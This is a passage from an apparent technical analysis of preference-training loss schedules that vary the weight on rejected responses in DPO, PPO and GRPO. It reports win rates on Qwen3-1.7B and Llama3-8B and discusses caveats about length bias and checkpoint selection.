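where $\mathcal{L}^+$ is the half that raises preferred responses, $\mathcal{L}^-$ is the half that lowers rejected ones, and $\lambda_t$ rises from zero to one. Standard DPO corresponds to a constant $\lambda_t$ of one half. On Qwen3-1.7B, standard DPO won 72.1 percent of comparisons with the model from before DPO, while several of the new schedules won between 83.6 and 87.9 percent. On Llama3-8B, the figure rose from 67.1 percent to between 69.5 and 77.5 percent. GPT-5.5 judged the answers without a correction for length, so longer answers may account for some of the gain.

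A schedule that reaches $\lambda_t = 1$ ends by training only on rejected responses, which seems to conflict with the finding that removing the positive half late in training lowered win rates. The researchers selected checkpoints by win rate on validation prompts, so the best models may come from before $\lambda_t$ reached 1.

In the PPO and GRPO experiments, the positive half of the loss stayed at full strength and only the negative half varied. Average scores rose on every task, but the chosen settings follow no common rule. One PPO schedule periodically weakened the negative updates by as much as 99 percent, while a GRPO schedule for customer-service tasks strengthened them by up to 80 percent. In a GRPO test on calling software functions, the chosen schedule never weakened them by more than 0.1 percent, too little to be a convincing cause of the improvement.
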